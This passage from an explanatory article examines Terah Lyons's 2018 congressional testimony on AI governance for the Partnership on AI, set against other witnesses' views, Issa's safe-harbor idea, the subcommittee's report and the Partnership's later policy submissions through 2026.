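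Hurd ended by asking the witnesses what they wanted from Congress. Lyons asked for more "knowledge transfer between those working on technology and those governing it", according to the House Oversight Committee transcript, and again offered the Partnership's members as a resource. She also asked policymakers to consider their own role in governing technology "within the context of a multistakeholder setting", where lawmakers would join the discussion alongside companies and campaigners. She did not say what lawmakers should do if a company ignored the conclusions of that discussion.

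### Did she prefer best practices to early regulation?

Lyons emphasised best practices in both versions of her testimony and hardly mentioned laws. Summaries often present the testimony as favouring best practices over early regulation, but the argument about timing came from Jack Clark of OpenAI. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, wanted researchers, companies and policymakers to agree on ethical norms first. These norms could later become "templates for law", and early agreement might spare the country "reactive regulation".

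Press coverage may have helped blur the two positions. *Experts advise lawmakers on how to overcome AI’s ethical challenges*, a report on the government technology news site FedScoop, attributed the case for American leadership on ethical norms to the witnesses as a group. It quoted Clark in support and did not mention Lyons, so someone who read only this report could easily mistake Clark's view for the whole panel's.

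Lyons didn't ask for legislation when Hurd's last question gave her the chance, but none of the other witnesses asked for a law regulating AI either. Buchanan wanted more public discussion and committees that studied important subjects before they became urgent. Clark hoped that further meetings would identify specific things to measure. Shapiro suggested hearings outside Washington, government purchasing that specified results instead of technical details, and a resolution setting a national goal such as fewer road deaths. Lyons's silence about legislation doesn't show that she opposed it, since Buchanan didn't ask for it either and it would be strange to read his testimony as opposition.

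Lyons also had institutional reasons to stay silent. The Partnership was new and, as she had reminded Hurd, had not yet settled many of its positions. It was also a 501(c)(3) charity, and American tax law limits how much such charities can lobby. The head of such an organisation would probably have avoided endorsing legislation whatever she privately thought. Her silence was therefore not an argument against regulation, though it may have suited the companies that funded the Partnership.

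### What the other witnesses argued

Shapiro came closest to opposing regulation. In *Testimony of Gary Shapiro*, he credited America's success with the internet to private leadership, government research and "light-touch regulation", and thought the same formula would work for AI. He saw no need for a "high-profile, top-down initiative" from the federal government. He preferred voluntary guidelines like those his trade association had written for wearable devices.

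His example of harmful regulation was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which was due to take effect the following month. He told the subcommittee that it would "kill people" by preventing hospitals from sharing medical information, but he cited no case. He later conceded that "sometimes the concern that government will act does drive industry to act". This is awkward for a defender of voluntary rules, because it suggests that they work best when companies expect compulsory ones.

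Clark was less hostile to law. He thought existing regulatory tools were inadequate because AI was developing too quickly and spreading too easily. When Issa asked whether the Commerce Department needed new powers to control AI exports, Clark answered that AI ran on consumer hardware and used mathematics that people could learn in high school. This is a good argument against controlling algorithms, but a weaker one against controlling the specialised chips that train the largest models. His evidence that norms work was also fairly thin. He said that research exposing bias in AI systems had usually led their operators to make substantive changes "without the need for hard laws", but he did not name a company that had done so.

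Clark also proposed that the government measure AI itself. Companies kept the performance of their self-driving cars secret, he wrote, and there was little information about where businesses and public agencies were using AI. He suggested giving one agency the main responsibility for measurement, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that develops technical standards. He also raised the possibility of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote more than 700 reports for the government between 1972 and 1995. With better information, he told Connolly, the government could "make the appropriate regulations before harm occurs".

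This proposal exposes a weakness in Lyons's offer to be a resource. Clark warned that however well-meaning he and the other witnesses were, the government would get the most accurate view of AI by learning about it directly. The Partnership had expertise that Congress lacked, but much of it came from companies that Congress might want to regulate. Lawmakers could better judge the Partnership's advice if they had their own source of measurements.

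Buchanan was the most sceptical about leaving matters to companies. He wrote in *Prepared Testimony* that "technology cannot replace policy" and used privacy as his example. One safeguard, differential privacy, adds random noise to personal data so that analysts can study a group without learning the truth about any individual. To explain it to Kelly, he imagined a survey asking members of Congress whether they had committed a crime. Each member secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a second flip decides the answer.

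Suppose 10% of the members had committed a crime. The half who answer truthfully would add 5 percentage points to the yes answers, and the half who answer at random would add another 25. An analyst who saw 30% answering yes could subtract the 25 and double the remainder to get the true figure of 10%. But nobody could tell whether a particular member's yes was true.

Differential privacy works, but Buchanan wrote that companies used such safeguards too rarely, "especially when they conflict with short-term financial interests". He told Kelly that the safeguards took great skill to build, and that collecting and viewing the data was part of some companies' business model. A best practice that only described differential privacy would help with the shortage of skill but would not change the business model. Even so, when Kelly asked how Congress could encourage stronger safeguards, Buchanan proposed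 measuring how companies handled Americans' data and did not suggest a mandate.

### Issa's safe harbor

Darrell Issa, a California Republican, came closest to proposing a law that would use best practices. He suggested a safe harbor, a legal rule that limits the liability of those who follow a specified practice, and noted that the House Judiciary Committee handled liability. He accepted that following best practices would not prevent every failure, but thought companies "doing the right things" should not face punitive consequences when something went wrong.

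For example, if experts agreed on a set of bias tests for software that ranks job applicants, a company that ran the tests and still sold a discriminatory product would owe less than one that had skipped them. This would give companies a financial reason to follow the experts' advice, which Lyons's model did not otherwise provide. But the experts who wrote the practices would also help decide how much an injured applicant could recover.

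Shapiro liked the idea and compared it to the law that limited a cardholder's liability to $50, which he said had made Americans comfortable with credit cards. The comparison is imperfect because that law protected consumers, while Issa's rule would protect companies from claims by consumers. Shapiro admitted that safe harbors would be "very difficult" to design, especially for privacy.

Issa then said he had seen a lot of heads nodding and asked, "Any noes?" Lyons neither supported nor opposed his proposal. She said she had no comments "about safe harbors specifically" and returned to the general importance of producing best practices. She explained that the Partnership existed because people had recognised the need to determine "what these guardrails should be", and that they could not do so without the policy community and other stakeholders.

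Buchanan answered more directly. He supported safe harbors if they rewarded practices that really protected privacy and improved security, but he thought the practices then in use fell far short of that. He warned against agreeing on "best practices that are not, in fact, anywhere near best practices" and considering the work finished. A safe harbor makes this danger worse because it gives companies that benefit from a weak standard a reason to resist a stronger one.

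Issa replied that a safe harbor need not freeze standards. He mentioned a man who lost a limb on a lathe made in 1932 and sued the manufacturer about 50 years later. Issa said Congress had to pass a law to stop courts from judging old machines by modern standards. He wanted similar protection for a product that met the standards of its day and that its maker no longer owned or controlled. Such protection would address part of Buchanan's objection, since each new product would have to meet the latest standard, but not the worry that the first standard might be poor. It also suits a lathe better than an online AI service, which the company still runs and can change after people start using it. Clark did not comment, and the discussion ended without a proposal for a bill.

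### A forecast of decades

Lyons wrongly guessed that more general AI was "probably decades" away. By late 2026, less than nine years after the hearing, a single AI model could write software, prove mathematical theorems and do many kinds of office work.

Although Lyons expected general AI to take decades, she told Hurd that it was already useful to think about it, and she wrote that people had to begin thinking about AI's challenges "starting now". None of her arguments about regulation depended on her forecast. The error in the forecast matters more for the Partnership's own plans, because its members had less time to agree on good practices than she expected.

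### The subcommittee's conclusions

The subcommittee's leaders came closer to recommending delay than Lyons had. Hurd and Kelly (2018) began the findings of *Rise of the Machines*, their September report on the three hearings, by calling AI "an immature technology". They wanted officials considering AI regulation to keep in mind the government's hands-off approach to the internet in the 1990s.

Officials should first ask whether existing rules already cover a risk and, if so, whether those rules are adequate. For example, software that helps radiologists detect wrist fractures already needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration, so the remaining question would be whether the agency's usual checks were good enough for AI. If existing rules didn't cover a risk, officials should consider changing them or adding new ones.

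Hurd and Kelly also wanted a "widely agreed upon standard" for measuring the safety and security of AI products before any new regulation, and expected NIST to be a key player in developing it. This order makes sense because a regulator needs a way to test whether a product complies. But they set no deadline and did not say whose agreement was needed, so companies could have delayed a rule they disliked by disputing the standard. They also applied the condition to all new regulations, including rules on bias, for which a measure of security might be of little use.

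Some of their other recommendations were less cautious. They said agencies should update privacy regulations for AI where necessary, and that the algorithms governments use in important decisions about people should be open to inspection. Their main request was more federal spending on research.

Hurd and Kelly mention the Partnership once in the text of their report, in a passage on bias, where they describe it and the AI Now Institute as civil society groups working on the problem. The label is odd, because technology companies founded the Partnership and filled half of its board. Hurd and Kelly cite testimony from Shapiro and Buchanan but not from Lyons. Their ideas about measurement, NIST and government competitions resemble Clark's proposals much more than hers. They encourage governments to discuss bias with academics, nonprofits and companies, as Lyons would have wanted, but the advice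 is too general to trace to her. The report provides no evidence that she influenced its conclusions.

### The Partnership's later advice to government

The Partnership later became the sort of resource Lyons had described, at least for federal agencies. Its *Policy Submission* page lists at least eight submissions to them between October 2021 and June 2025. Three concerned work by NIST, including its framework for managing AI risks and a report on synthetic content. Others went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, on powerful models that anyone can download, and to the Federal Election Commission, on AI in campaign advertisements. In most cases the Partnership was responding to an agency's request for public comments, not campaigning for a law of its own.

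The Partnership on AI's June 2025 submission on the federal plan for AI research made more specific requests than Lyons had made of Congress. The Partnership on AI (2025) again denied being a trade group or an advocacy organisation, but it asked the government to keep funding the National Science Foundation and to support NIST's work on AI safety. It also wanted more research on AI assurance, which covers the tests, audits and certificates that give people grounds to trust a system. Some of its advice favoured organisations like itself, such as the recommendation that officials who award research grants give weight to projects involving academia, civil society and industry.

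The submission also explains why voluntary practice may not be enough. The Partnership on AI wrote that companies have "insufficient economic incentive" to assure their systems comprehensively because shareholders press them to launch products quickly, and that smaller firms may lack the resources. Buchanan had made a similar point about privacy in 2018. The submission's explanation is striking from a body with so many company directors, although the Partnership noted that the submission did not necessarily reflect any particular partner's view. The remedy it proposed was federal support for research and standards, which would make testing easier without requiring companies to do it.

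In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. Within a week, the Partnership on AI responded with *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*, which welcomed the plan's support for open models and for evaluating AI systems. It said the plan included too little about risks such as hallucinations (false information presented as fact) and about independent checks on the private systems that people and businesses use. It also called for agencies to involve workers in designing training policies and in studying AI's effects on jobs. This recommendation is close to Lyons's argument that the people AI affects should take part in governing it.

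By then the main dispute in Washington was over pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a large bill, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. In December President Trump issued an order seeking a single national policy, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Another order, in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework for federal engagement with developers of the most advanced models, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). That month a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would require outside audits and incident reports from such developers, according to the accounting firm EY.

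The Partnership's response to the Action Plan, published less than four weeks after the Senate vote, does not mention state laws. Web searches turn up no Partnership statement on pre-emption or on either executive order. The closest is in its June 2025 submission, where it warned that inconsistent requirements could place "insurmountable compliance burdens" on AI developers. It was discussing international cooperation, and it asked for research on making different jurisdictions' rules compatible. Supporters of pre-emption make a similar complaint about state laws, but it would be a stretch to read the Partnership's warning as support for overriding the states. Its members may simply disagree about pre-emption, as they did over bans on facial recognition.

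The Partnership has continued to work on assurance. It consulted widely in 2025 and plans a roadmap for policymakers and the organisations that test AI, according to its *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* page. If Congress required outside audits, companies would need competent auditors, and auditors would need agreed methods. The Partnership could help supply those methods without having taken a side on the bill.
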